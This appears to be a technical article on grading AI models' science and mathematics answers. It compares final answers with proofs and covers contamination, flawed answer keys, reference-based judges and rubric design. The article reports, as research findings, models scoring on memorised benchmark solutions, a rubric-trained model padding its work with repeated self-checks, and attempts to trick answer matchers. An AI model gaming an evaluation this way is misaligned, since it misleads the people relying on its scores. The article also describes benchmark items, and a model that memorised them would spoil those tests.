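Grading answers and proofs on the same problems gives a cleaner comparison. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) did this for part of *The Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of more than 5,000 model-written proofs graded by 13 former olympiad contestants and finalists for national teams. For 112 problems from contests that check only the final answer, they kept the solutions with correct final answers and had the graders check the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost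 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

When two people graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, from which Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each human grader is wrong about 5% of the time. Grading error could therefore explain some of Gemini's 8% loss, but o3's loss is too large to explain that way. The loss from invalid reasoning differs so much between models that an evaluator can't measure it on one model and apply it to another.

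### How far newer models have closed the gap

On olympiad problems, the gap between final-answer and proof scores has mostly closed. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO scored 80.0% on IMO-Bench's short answers and 65.7% on its advanced proofs. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that by February 2026 a system built from publicly available Gemini models had beaten that proof score under human grading. *Beyond Benchmarks*, which presents the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 reached 98% on the 2026 USAMO. The best of the 11 models that Petrov and colleagues tested on the 2025 USAMO averaged 30%.

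Final answers could not have revealed this, because they were already good when the proofs were bad. It is less clear how well this applies to science. Olympiad graders demand a proof that no other solution exists, while a physicist may be content with a solution that works. But a research answer can go wrong in more places than a contest answer, and fewer of those errors show in the last line. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the short olympiad questions in FrontierScience and 25% on its research tasks, where Wang and colleagues also gave points for intermediate steps. The tasks differ and the pass threshold is strict, so the 52-point difference doesn't measure faulty reasoning alone.

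Questions with pictures provide a second case, though with older models. In *MMReason*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) show a model that calculates a wrong number over several steps and then picks the correct option anyway. When they removed the options from MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, GPT-4o's score fell from 63.8% to 40.8%, and the score of Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, fell from 58.2% to 37.8%. They conclude that the models' intermediate steps are wrong in most cases. The drop alone can't establish that, because it doesn't show which steps failed or how many of the lost correct answers had been guesses.

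In their own benchmark, GPT-4o splits each response into steps and compares them with a worked solution. A correct step earns a full mark, and a step that the judge can't verify earns half, since a problem may have several valid solutions. Three leading models were almost level on final answers but further apart on steps. GPT-4o scored 25.7% on final answers and 42.1% on steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25.1% and 36.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 24.9% and 33.3%. GPT-4o's lead on steps is suspect because it was grading its own work. Still, all three scored higher on steps than on answers, so the final-answer scores of about 25% did not reflect a good deal of partly correct work.

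### Saturation

Even where a final answer is the right thing to measure, a fixed set of questions becomes less useful over time. When GPQA appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% and human experts scored 70%. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%, according to Wang and colleagues. Artificial Analysis now lists a top score of 96.3%.

The remaining 3.7% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is about seven questions. The benchmark's makers can't rule out that more than seven answers in the key are wrong. A model that gains another two points may know more science, or it may have matched a few more of the key's mistakes. The test can still identify weak models, but it no longer distinguishes between strong ones.

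Test makers usually respond with harder questions, often using current models to find them. FrontierScience tested its draft questions on OpenAI's internal models and discarded or changed many of those the models solved. This selection partly explains the low scores at launch. Wang and colleagues expect the selection to bias the test against OpenAI's models relative to others, so comparisons between companies on such a test need care.

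### Leaked questions

A benchmark is *contaminated* when its questions or answers have entered a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer it couldn't work out. When Yao and colleagues removed the options from a question, the model still replied with an option letter. It had probably seen the question before, because the prompt didn't show which letter went with which answer.

Most cases of memorisation are harder to spot. Luong and colleagues had experts and language models alter known olympiad problems by changing numbers, renaming objects, rewriting equations or adding irrelevant details. Every model they compared did worse on the altered versions. Memorised answers would explain the drop, but so would the changes that made problems harder.

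Leaks can inflate scores on free-response questions even when the full reasoning is graded, because a model can memorise a published proof as well as a multiple-choice answer. The advanced proofs in IMO-Bench, all graded by human experts, include 18 new problems, six altered ones from the 2024 IMO, and six copied unchanged from the 2025 USAMO. Grok 4 Heavy, an xAI model tested four months after that USAMO, scored 76.2% on the unchanged problems, 7.1% on the altered ones and 11.1% on the new ones. Gemini Deep Think's scores were much closer together, at 69.0%, 76.2% and 61.1% in the same order. Six problems are too few to prove that Grok had seen the solutions, and the USAMO problems may be easier. But testing Grok on the unchanged problems alone would have badly overestimated its performance on the others.

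Using new problems, as Petrov and colleagues did, works only once, so another safeguard is to keep some questions secret. FrontierScience has more than 700 questions but published only 160, which makes it possible to spot a model that does much better on the public set. Secrecy also requires trust in whoever holds the questions. FrontierMath, a test of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, is almost entirely private, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) discloses that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it.

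### Wrong answer keys

The harder a question is, the fewer people can check its answer key. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions, some multiple-choice but most with short free answers. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI tools to audit HLE's biology and chemistry questions. It found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full.

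*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower figure. Expert reviewers disputed 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as an error.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, and "uncertain" often meant that the reviewers lacked the expertise to decide, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left uncertain did not all have wrong answer keys.

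One of the wrong answer keys concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often drafts are accepted when the same model does both jobs. The key gave a rate below 1, because different chip routines produce slightly different numbers. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so a candidate that reasoned correctly would have lost the mark.

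Across seven models, the corrections raised scores by about 8 to 12 points. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.35% to 43.3% on the whole test, and from 14.44% to 52.48% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The models' ranking stayed the same, except that the corrections broke a tie. Some of the rise may be an artefact, since Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models to find suspect answer keys and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but this process is more likely to catch a wrong key when it differs from the models' answers than when it matches them.

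FrontierMath had similar trouble even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. All of its problems are free-response, and the candidate submits a short program that returns the answer. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version in June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to a summary of Epoch AI's posts in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

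In both audits, the old scores ranked the models fairly well but were a poor measure of how good any of them was. A claim such as "the model solves a third of these problems" needs a more accurate answer key than a claim that one model beats another.

Grading the reasoning requires an answer key with correct explanations as well as correct answers. Among the HLE mathematics questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't accept unchanged, 36.8% of the answers and 65.9% of the written explanations were wrong. The figures for biology and medicine were almost the same. An evaluator who wants a judge to check steps against such explanations would have to correct them first.

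### Choosing what to grade

A final-answer score measures only how often the candidate gives the right value on questions of this kind. That is enough for a user who needs only the value or will check it independently, such as a chemist who asks for a predicted melting point and then measures it. It is also usually enough to rule a candidate out. A candidate that almost never gets the right answer on clear free-response questions with a correct answer key probably can't carry out the derivations, although QwQ's "2" is an exception.

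The reasoning needs grading when the claim is that a model can derive, prove, explain or design something, because other people will then rely on the steps. It also needs grading when the right answer is easy to guess, when the result holds only under assumptions the user has to know about, or when someone wants to predict performance on longer problems. In these cases the grader assesses the candidate's written argument, which may differ from the process that produced the answer but is the part that matters to a reader who will use it.

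Grading every response is expensive and requires a judge model that knows the field well, but checking a sample of the right answers is often enough. In the five-step example, an evaluator could draw 100 of the candidate's right answers at random and have experts check the derivations. About 57 would be sound, and multiplying that share by the candidate's 70% accuracy gives the true completion rate of 40%. The standard error of this estimate is about 3.5 points, small enough to tell 40% from 70%. The evaluator has to ask for written derivations from the start, because experts can't check reasoning from the letters alone, and has to repeat the check for each new model.

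## Grading short free answers against a reference answer

Answer matching can replace multiple-choice options when the evaluator needs only a final answer. It works well if each question has one right answer, so preparing the questions takes much of the effort.

### Preparing the questions and references

Old multiple-choice tests are a convenient source of questions, but candidates often need the options to know how specific to be. Without them, a candidate could answer "What limits the growth of algae in this lake?" with "nutrients", "phosphorus" or "runoff from farms".

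To adapt MMLU-Pro for free answers, Chandak and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek V3 rate from 1 to 10 how well each question worked without its answer options. They kept the questions that scored at least 8. Two of the researchers then read a sample and marked whether each question was specific enough and had only one correct answer, not counting paraphrases.

Evaluators have to do this checking themselves, because candidates rarely point out a badly specified question. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models express uncertainty, models answered 471 questions that left out something essential. They noted the missing context or stated an assumption in only 27 of those answers, and 52% of the answers were wrong. Evaluators can't tell such failures from missing knowledge by looking at a benchmark score.

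Rewriting can fix some questions, but it can also make them easier. The nitrogen question asks for "the total change in entropy". A clearer version would ask for the total entropy change of the gas and its surroundings, in J/K. That wording is unambiguous, but it also reminds the candidate to include the surroundings, which Gemma left out.

The olympiad half of FrontierScience avoids most of this because former medallists and team coaches wrote its questions for free response from the start. Wang and colleagues told them to define every variable, including the unknown, specify sign conventions, and name the unit and its symbol. One chemistry question in HLE even prescribes the notation for each step of a reaction.

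The reference answer also needs to be written carefully. A FrontierScience chemistry problem asks for five compounds, and its reference gives each one as a chemical name and in two standard text notations for molecular structures. This lets the judge recognise a right answer in any of the three forms without converting between them.

Numerical references also need a tolerance, and the published rules can disagree. Under FrontierScience's rule of rounding to one decimal place, 0.12 matches 0.14, although they are 15% apart, and 1,234 doesn't match 1,230, although they differ by only 0.3%. Chandak and colleagues instead allow a relative error of less than 1%, which they define as

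|response − reference| ÷ mean(response, reference)

This works for both examples but fails when the reference is zero. On the nitrogen question, any positive response has an error of 200%, however small it is, and an exact zero gives 0 ÷ 0. Writing a tolerance next to each reference, such as "0 J/K, within 0.05", is safer.

### Instructions for the candidate and the judge

The candidate model can reason freely, but it should mark its final answer clearly. Chandak and colleagues had models put the final answer between tags and graded only that part. This keeps a persuasive derivation from influencing the judge, but the judge may miss a unit or definition that the candidate gave earlier.

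*StudyBench* (2026) uses a judge as a fallback in its automatic answer checker. The judge receives the official solution and the candidate's full solution to a physics or astronomy problem, but is instructed to compare only the final answers. A right answer passes even if the reasoning was imperfect, and a correct derivation that ends in a wrong number fails. Using the judge as a fallback makes sense wherever a program can check the easy numerical cases exactly.

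In either set-up, the prompt should tell the judge not to solve the problem, because a judge that works out its own answer may grade against that answer instead of the reference.

The evaluator also has to decide how to grade awkward responses before seeing any, since a rule chosen afterwards can favour one candidate. The prompt in *CoSineVerifier* (2025), a system for checking answers to scientific calculations, covers several common cases. The judge must fail a response that breaks off unfinished, or one that gives an answer and then negates it at the end. It must pass a correct number without a unit. If the reference lists several equivalent answers, one is enough, but if they differ in meaning, the response has to give them all. The judge can also use a Python interpreter and a unit converter instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

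Rules about hedging can change scores by several percentage points. *Wrong with Confidence* reports that models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. These and the other published rates imply that the models were right about 56% of the time. A rule that failed every hedged answer would have cut their score to about 49%, and more than a third of the answers it failed would have been right. A better rule is to ignore words such as "probably" when the response settles on one answer, and to fail a response that leaves the choice open.

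### Two olympiad questions, graded

In one FrontierScience biology question, researchers treat human cells with a drug that blocks topoisomerase I, an enzyme that relieves twisting in DNA. The RNA from gene X then comes out about 300 bases shorter than the gene's sequence predicts. When the researchers add a second drug, trichostatin A, most of the RNA returns to the predicted length. The question asks for the main driver of the gene's alternative splicing, in which a cell joins different pieces of the same gene's RNA. The reference answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate", the speed at which the enzyme that makes the RNA moves along the gene. Blocking topoisomerase I slows that enzyme down, and trichostatin A lets it speed up again by loosening the packing of the DNA.

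In one physics question, two masses are a distance R apart in a rotating coordinate system with its origin at their centre of mass. The second mass is a fraction α of the total. The candidate has to find, to first order in α, the point on the negative x-axis where a third mass would be in equilibrium. The reference answer is (−R[1 + (5/12)α], 0).

The responses below are invented, to show how a judge should treat them.

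| Reference | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| RNA polymerase elongation rate | How fast RNA polymerase II moves along the gene | Accept |
| RNA polymerase elongation rate | Histone acetylation | Reject |
| RNA polymerase elongation rate | Elongation rate and histone acetylation | Depends on the rule for several answers |
| (−R[1 + (5/12)α], 0) | x = −R − 5αR/12, y = 0 | Accept |
| (−R[1 + (5/12)α], 0) | (−R, 0) | Reject |

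Histone acetylation, a chemical change to the proteins that DNA wraps around, is a plausible wrong answer. It is a different process from the one in the reference, but trichostatin A does increase it, and a judge could accept it on the grounds that it affects the speed of the polymerase. An evaluator who expects this mistake can add a note to the reference, such as "do not accept histone acetylation or chromatin structure alone".

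The response with two causes could pass or fail under published prompts. Under HLE's prompt, the judge must answer "no" if there is any ambiguity, and naming two causes when the question asks for the main one is ambiguous. Chandak and colleagues' prompt allows additional correct answers as long as the response covers everything in the reference, but the reference doesn't show whether the extra cause is correct. The FrontierScience prompt requires a full match and doesn't mention extra answers.

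For a question about the main driver, it seems right to reject an answer that only lists causes. Otherwise a candidate could get credit by naming every possible process. The rule shouldn't exclude a response such as "acetylation speeds up the polymerase, and its elongation rate determines the splicing", which mentions two processes but identifies one as the driver.

The physics answer (−R, 0) shows why a tolerance for numbers shouldn't apply to formulas. If α is 0.01, the missing term changes the position by only 0.4%. A program that compared the two formulas at that value would accept the response under a 1% tolerance, although the candidate left out the only difficult part of the answer.

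Other correct forms are harder to recognise. The question also defines β as the first mass's share of the total, so α + β = 1, and −R(17 − 5β)/12 is the same position. But the question asked for an expression in R and α, so the evaluator has to decide whether the form matters. Another candidate might place the point at a distance R(1 − 7α/12) from the first mass, on the side away from the second. This is also the same point, since the first mass is at −αR. A judge that only compares coefficients will reject this answer because it has a 7 instead of a 5. The question avoids this dispute by asking for coordinates.

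Two existing collections can help evaluators check whether a judge handles such cases. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds a test set from real model responses and uses field-specific transformations to produce equivalent answers in different forms. *VerifyBench* (2025) contains about 4,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a reference answer and a model's response.

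### How Humanity's Last Exam uses a judge

About 76% of HLE's questions require a short exact answer. The candidate must give an explanation, an answer and its confidence as a percentage. OpenAI's o3-mini then judges the response by filling in four fields.

The judge first copies the final answer from the response, or writes "None" if it can't find an exact one. Then it explains any meaningful difference from the reference, gives a verdict of yes or no, and records the candidate's confidence. The prompt forbids solving the problem or arguing for a different answer. Because the judge writes down the extracted answer, someone checking a disputed verdict can see whether the judge misread the response or made a mistake comparing the answer with the reference.

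Comparing an answer with the reference sometimes requires mathematical work. In an example from Phan and colleagues, the reference is cos(π/n) ÷ [2(1 + cos(π/n))] and the candidate's answer is cot(π/n) ÷ [2 cot(π/2n)]. The judge uses a half-angle identity to show that they are equal, without solving the original problem. A judge that couldn't do trigonometry would have got the verdict wrong.

The judge may accept a number within "a small margin of error", but the prompt doesn't define "small". If the candidate gives no confidence, the judge records 100%, so a candidate that often omits its confidence may seem more overconfident than it is.

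HLE also used a judge, GPT-4o, to choose its questions. The submission system tried each question on several leading models, and a short-answer question was supposed to go forward only if every model failed it. If the judge wrongly rejected a correct answer, an easy question could look hard enough to include. The instructions to human reviewers warned that the answer matching sometimes produced such false negatives, and asked them to check that the model had really got the question wrong. Any errors they missed would have biased the test towards questions whose right answers are hard for a judge to recognise.

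### Comparing answer matching with the alternatives

Chandak and colleagues tested whether answer matching agrees with a trustworthy grader. They started with the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, because a rule-based program can check its answers reliably. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the responses. The table gives each grading method's agreement with the program as Scott's pi, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

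| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Candidate marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option the candidate rates most probable, without seeing the list | 0.07 |

A tiny model with the reference therefore graded much better than a model about 400 times its size without it. The candidate got about half the problems right, so a pi of 0.97 means the small matcher and the program graded only one or two responses in a hundred differently. DeepSeek V3 without a reference graded about 14 in a hundred differently from the program.

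The multiple-choice figure compares whether the candidate picked the right option with whether it solved the same problem in its own words. In 85% of the cases where the two results differed, the candidate succeeded only when it had the options.

When the candidate had to mark every option true or false, it scored about 50%, close to the 52% it scored under answer matching. But a pi of 0.43 at these pass rates means the two methods disagreed on more than a quarter of the individual problems.

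No program can check science answers written in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded them by hand. For GPQA Diamond, they graded four models' answers to all 198 questions, or 792 responses. For MMLU-Pro, they graded one response to each of 800 questions, spread evenly across subjects. They used web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and about five minutes on each set of four GPQA responses. The analysis covers the 126 GPQA questions and 493 MMLU-Pro questions that both graders considered specific and thought had a single answer.

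The results were similar to those on MATH. Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, agreed with a human grader almost as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Larger DeepSeek and Llama models were within the range of human disagreement. Judges without a reference matched human grading less closely, and multiple choice matched it even less closely. More than 80% of the errors that DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made without a reference were false positives, so these judges overrated the candidates.

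Removing the options cut the GPQA scores by more than 20 points and changed the models' ranking. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell considerably. On GPQA Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout were among the models that fell most, while several commercial chat models rose, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of these changes were statistically significant, though with 126 questions, many small changes in rank are noise. Switching between three matchers caused no significant changes in rank.

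Across 17 candidate models, answer matching with DeepSeek V3 cost no more in total than a multiple-choice test, and with Llama 4 Scout it could cost less. Most of the cost comes from the candidates' output, which is shorter without options, and the matcher adds little. These figures exclude the cost of having people select and rewrite the questions, which may well be the largest expense for a new benchmark.

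### How far to trust the comparison

The human graders also worked from the reference answers. The questions span too many fields for two people to judge from their own knowledge, and the graders could look at the multiple-choice options when unsure. Their agreement with the matchers therefore shows that a small model can compare an answer with a reference about as well as a person can, but not that the verdicts are scientifically correct. Audits have found that reference answers on hard benchmarks are often wrong, and when one is, the human and the matcher will make the same mistake.

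Faulty answer keys also make judges without a reference look slightly worse than they are. When such a judge accepts a correct answer that contradicts a faulty key, the comparison counts the judgment as a false positive. This can't explain the large gap on MATH, where the rule-based checks are reliable, but it may account for a few of the errors on the other two sets.

The filtering limits the result more. DeepSeek V3's ratings cut MMLU-Pro from about 12,000 questions to 5,500, and the human check then kept 493 of the 800 sampled. Roughly 28% of the original questions would survive both steps. GPQA Diamond retained 64% of its questions. The surviving MMLU-Pro questions include far fewer from law, psychology and history, so a benchmark converted this way tests a narrower range of subjects. Near-human agreement on questions with one clear answer is also weak evidence of how a matcher would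 do on the rest.

Chandak and colleagues also didn't study whether candidates could trick the matcher with vague or multiple answers. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) found that such answers generally didn't raise scores and that yes-or-no grading was harder to trick than partial credit, although one small matcher was far too lenient.

More seriously, a judge may not follow the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against them. They gave each judge two responses per question, one that agreed with the wrong reference and one that agreed with the original. A judge that only compared each response with the reference would have done equally well with either reference.

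On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% when random answers from the same dataset replaced them. It would have scored 50% by rejecting every answer. Qwen3 30B did about as badly, but its reasoning version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%, and GPT-5 from 97.6% to 95.3%. Detailed instructions and step-by-step prompts didn't solve the problem for the affected judges.

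Random replacements are often absurd, which may have led the judges to ignore them. When the wrong reference was plausible, as errors in real answer keys usually are, GPT-4o still scored 77.1%. GPT-5's results suggest that newer judges are safer, but *Task Matters* (2025) warns against assuming so. In its tests of conflicts between a model's knowledge and the text in its prompt, GPT-5.2 had the steepest decline on one measure. This is only indirect evidence about grading because the measure came from a broader set of tasks.

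A judge that overrides a wrong reference answer may occasionally give a candidate the right mark. But it will also reject correct answers that differ from its own, and a benchmark of hard science questions is likely to have many of those. The evaluator can test for this by swapping the reference answers on a few dozen questions and checking whether the verdicts change.

Even well-defined questions can produce many wrong verdicts. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded six leading physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them. Grading errors were the main problem on two, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. Across all six, benchmark faults such as wrong reference solutions and ambiguous questions accounted for 63% of the error cases the experts audited. The published scores substantially understated how well the best models solve such problems, so when a model scores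 low on answer matching, it may be worth reading some of the rejected answers before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Questions that matching can't handle

Answer matching assumes that the reference covers every correct answer. Suppose a question asks for an alcohol with the formula C₄H₁₀O. There are four, not counting mirror images. If the reference names only butan-1-ol, the judge would reject the other three. The evaluator can list all four in this case, but nobody can write a complete list for a request such as "propose a molecule that binds to this protein".

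Some answers are easier to check directly than to compare with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues give the example of drawing a network in which the shortest path between two points has a certain length. A program can measure that path quickly. To grade by matching, the evaluator would need every valid network as a reference, and the judge would have to work out whether the candidate had drawn one of them with the points arranged differently. A short program can also check the alcohol question by counting the atoms and looking for the OH group. When such a test exists, the evaluator should use it instead of a judge.

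Proofs, explanations and experimental plans usually have neither a complete list of right answers nor a simple test. For these, Chandak and colleagues suggest giving the judge a rubric.

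## Writing and applying a rubric for research answers

Experts can usually list what a good review of an animal study or a good plan for a cloning experiment should contain, but turning that list into a fair rubric is harder. OpenAI has published two science benchmarks that grade with rubrics, and their samples show how to write criteria and how scoring can go wrong.

The research half of FrontierScience has 60 published tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. Doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors based them on real research that would take an expert at least three to five hours, and calibrated them to a pass threshold of seven points out of ten. Wang and colleagues averaged each model's results over 30 trials, with GPT-5 as the judge. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-5 both had a pass rate of 25%.

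*LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger set, with 750 life-science tasks and 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. The 173 writers all had doctorates and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. More than half the tasks come with files, such as sequencing data or microscope images. A response passes if it earns 70% of the points.

### Turning a task into criteria

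A full solution by the person who set the task is a good starting point for a rubric, and FrontierScience required one from every writer. The writer can then turn each place where a competent colleague might go wrong into a criterion.

One FrontierScience task is about waves in a magnetized plasma, which is a gas of charged particles in a magnetic field. The rubric gives 1 point for the general formula that links a wave's frequency to its wavelength, 1 point for simplifying the formula correctly for a cold plasma, and 1.5 points for the condition under which the waves become unstable. A candidate that makes a mistake only in the last step keeps the other points, and the evaluator can see where it failed.

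Criteria for caveats should be just as specific. In one LifeSciBench task, the candidate reviews a flawed analysis of DNA from liver biopsies. The rubric gives 4 points for noticing that the researchers measured ageing in liver with a method developed and validated in blood, and 5 for explaining that a raw difference in averages doesn't show faster ageing, rather than giving points for "discussing limitations". But a criterion can be too specific. Ten points in the same rubric depend on recommending one particular quality-control method. If other sound methods exist, the rubric's writer should list them; otherwise, a judge that follows the rubric literally will reject them.

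Liu and colleagues told their writers to put a single claim, calculation or decision in each criterion, and to make sure a grader could tell from the response alone whether the criterion was met. Combining claims can make the score unclear. For example, one criterion in a FrontierScience rubric about a conducting polymer gives a point for explaining that the molecule is flat because its building blocks are flat "AND" nothing crowds them enough to twist them. The rubric doesn't specify whether a response with only one of these facts earns zero or half a point, so the judge has to guess. Another criterion in the same rubric avoids this problem by giving half a point for each part.

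When an idea is hard to split, the writer can describe what earns full, partial and no credit. For example, a rubric about phthalocyanine dyes gives half a point for describing how the molecules gain electrons, and a full point only if the response also relates the pattern to their electronic structure.

Awarding points for visible effort is risky. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to maximise a rubric score. One was trained with an earlier method that gave each response a single rubric total. In 48.1% of its attempts at a mathematics contest, it repeatedly rewrote and rechecked the same steps, and many attempts never finished. Xie and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that reward self-correction whether or not it improves the answer. The same behaviour can affect an evaluation, because the model being graded may have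 been trained on similar rubrics. A criterion such as "checks the result" should therefore specify the check and what it ought to show.

### When the rubric asks for more than the question

A rubric with sensible criteria can still grade a different task from the one the candidate received. In one LifeSciBench task, the candidate gets gene-activity measurements from many small spots on a slice of cervical tumour. It has to sort the spots into four clusters, name the main cell type in each, and recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies. These therapies bind to an antigen, a protein on the surface of tumour cells. For each recommended target, the candidate must also report how common the antigen is inside and outside the tumour, and two statistics that describe the difference.

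The criteria printed in the paper total 76 points. The table shows scores for two answers that get everything right about the therapies they recommend. The rubric gives points for recommendations for only two antigens, NECTIN4 and HER3.

| Part of the rubric | Points | Recommends NECTIN4 therapy | Recommends NECTIN4 and HER3 therapies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters labelled correctly, with no immune cluster | 30 | 30 | 30 |
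| NECTIN4 as a target, as a choice for this patient, and its drug | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| HER3 as a target, as a choice for this patient, and its drug | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| F3 as a target, with four figures | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| TROP2 and HER2 as targets | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Caveat about checkpoint inhibitors, another type of drug | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 76 | 47 (62%) | 61 (80%) |

The question allows a single recommendation, but the answer that gives one fails. Adding a second therapy turns the fail into a comfortable pass.

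The printed rubric is abridged. All five antigens have criteria for their figures, but the paper shows only those for F3, which are worth 6 points. If the other four have the same, the full rubric totals 100 points, and the two answers would score 53 and 73 with the required figures. The second answer would then be only three points above the pass mark. The six points for NECTIN4's drug also require the candidate to mention that the drug isn't yet standard treatment for cervical cancer. Without that remark, the second answer could lose all six and fail with 67.

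On the same assumption, a third answer could label the clusters, list all five antigens with their figures, recommend no therapy, and still pass with a score of 75.

Liu and colleagues deliberately left their questions somewhat open to test whether a model knows how much detail to give. A scientist might well want to see the antigens the candidate considered and rejected. But the question asks for figures only on the recommended targets, and the candidate can't ask what else the reader wants, so the score depends partly on guessing how long a list the rubric's writer had in mind. Reviewers were supposed to catch requirements that the question didn't mention, and this task had gone through at least two rounds of expert review.

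The writer could fix this mismatch by changing the question to ask for the figures on all five antigens, or by changing the rubric to give full credit for one well-supported choice. The rubric could also deduct points for recommending F3, which is present on 80% to 90% of the spots outside the tumour. LifeSciBench allows deductions, but none of its printed criteria uses one, so under those criteria a candidate loses nothing by adding more material. Before launch, the writer can check that the question and rubric match by writing the shortest answer that an expert would accept as complete and seeing whether it passes.

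The figures for F3 also show how tolerances can conflict. One criterion accepts a prevalence of 80% to 90% outside the tumour, and another accepts a specificity of 12% to 16%. Specificity usually means the share of non-tumour spots that lack the antigen, which is 100% minus that prevalence. A candidate that reports 89% and 11% therefore satisfies the first criterion and fails the second, although both numbers describe the same measurement. The writer could drop one criterion and set the range for the other to the spread of results from rerunning the analysis with several reasonable settings.

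### What the weights reward

Another LifeSciBench task is about an antibody against PILRA, an immune-cell protein, as a possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Researchers tested it in mice that had weakened immune systems and carried human microglia, the brain's immune cells. The test-taker has to explain the limits of the experiment and decide whether the results are enough to support the treatment.

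The rubric has eleven criteria worth 72 points, but concluding that the experiment isn't sufficient earns only five. A response could list every limitation, wrongly conclude that the evidence is sufficient, and still score 93%. Six criteria, worth 36 points in total, all concern immune cells outside the brain, which these mice can't model properly. A response that misses this idea can't score above 50%. That may be a reasonable penalty for missing the main flaw, but it is much larger than the points assigned to any single criterion.

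In a cloning task, the candidate must join three pieces of DNA in order inside a plasmid, a ring of DNA. It designs six primers, short sequences used to copy the pieces and give them matching ends. The rubric totals 100 points, including repeated criteria that the paper omits to save space. Each primer earns 3 points for the section that binds to the right piece, 6 for routine features such as an enzyme's cutting site, and 6 for the end that joins the next piece. Naming the four joining sequences earns another 10.

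A response that gets both joins between the pieces wrong and everything else right loses 24 points on four primers and 5 on the joining sequences. It scores 71% and passes, even though the plan wouldn't produce the intended construct. The response makes up for a fatal error with 36 points for routine features, most of which repeat the same two decisions for each primer.

Giving the joins more weight would help, but it is clearer to require correct joins for a pass, whatever the total score. The evaluator can then use points for everything that makes a workable plan better.

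### How a pass threshold changes the score

Small grading errors matter most near a pass threshold. Suppose the judge's total on a ten-point rubric differs from the correct total by a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. If the threshold is seven, an answer worth 6.5 passes 31% of the time, because an error of +0.5 or more is enough. An answer worth 7.5 fails just as often, while an answer worth 5 passes about 2% of the time.

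An error of one point is realistic. A judge using a rubric with ten one-point criteria would produce it by getting each criterion wrong about 11% of the time, if the mistakes were independent.

These errors don't necessarily cancel out across a benchmark. Suppose a candidate gives 100 answers, of which 40 are worth 5.5 points, 30 are worth 6.5, 20 are worth 7.5 and 10 are worth 8.5. Its true pass rate is 30%. With the same one-point error, the expected pass rate is 35%, even though the judge is neither lenient nor strict on average, because more answers lie just below the threshold than just above it. A stronger candidate, with most of its answers just above the threshold, would have its pass rate lowered.

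A threshold also changes how far apart candidates appear. Liu and colleagues report both the average share of points and the share of tasks passed:

| Model, June 2026 | Points earned | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

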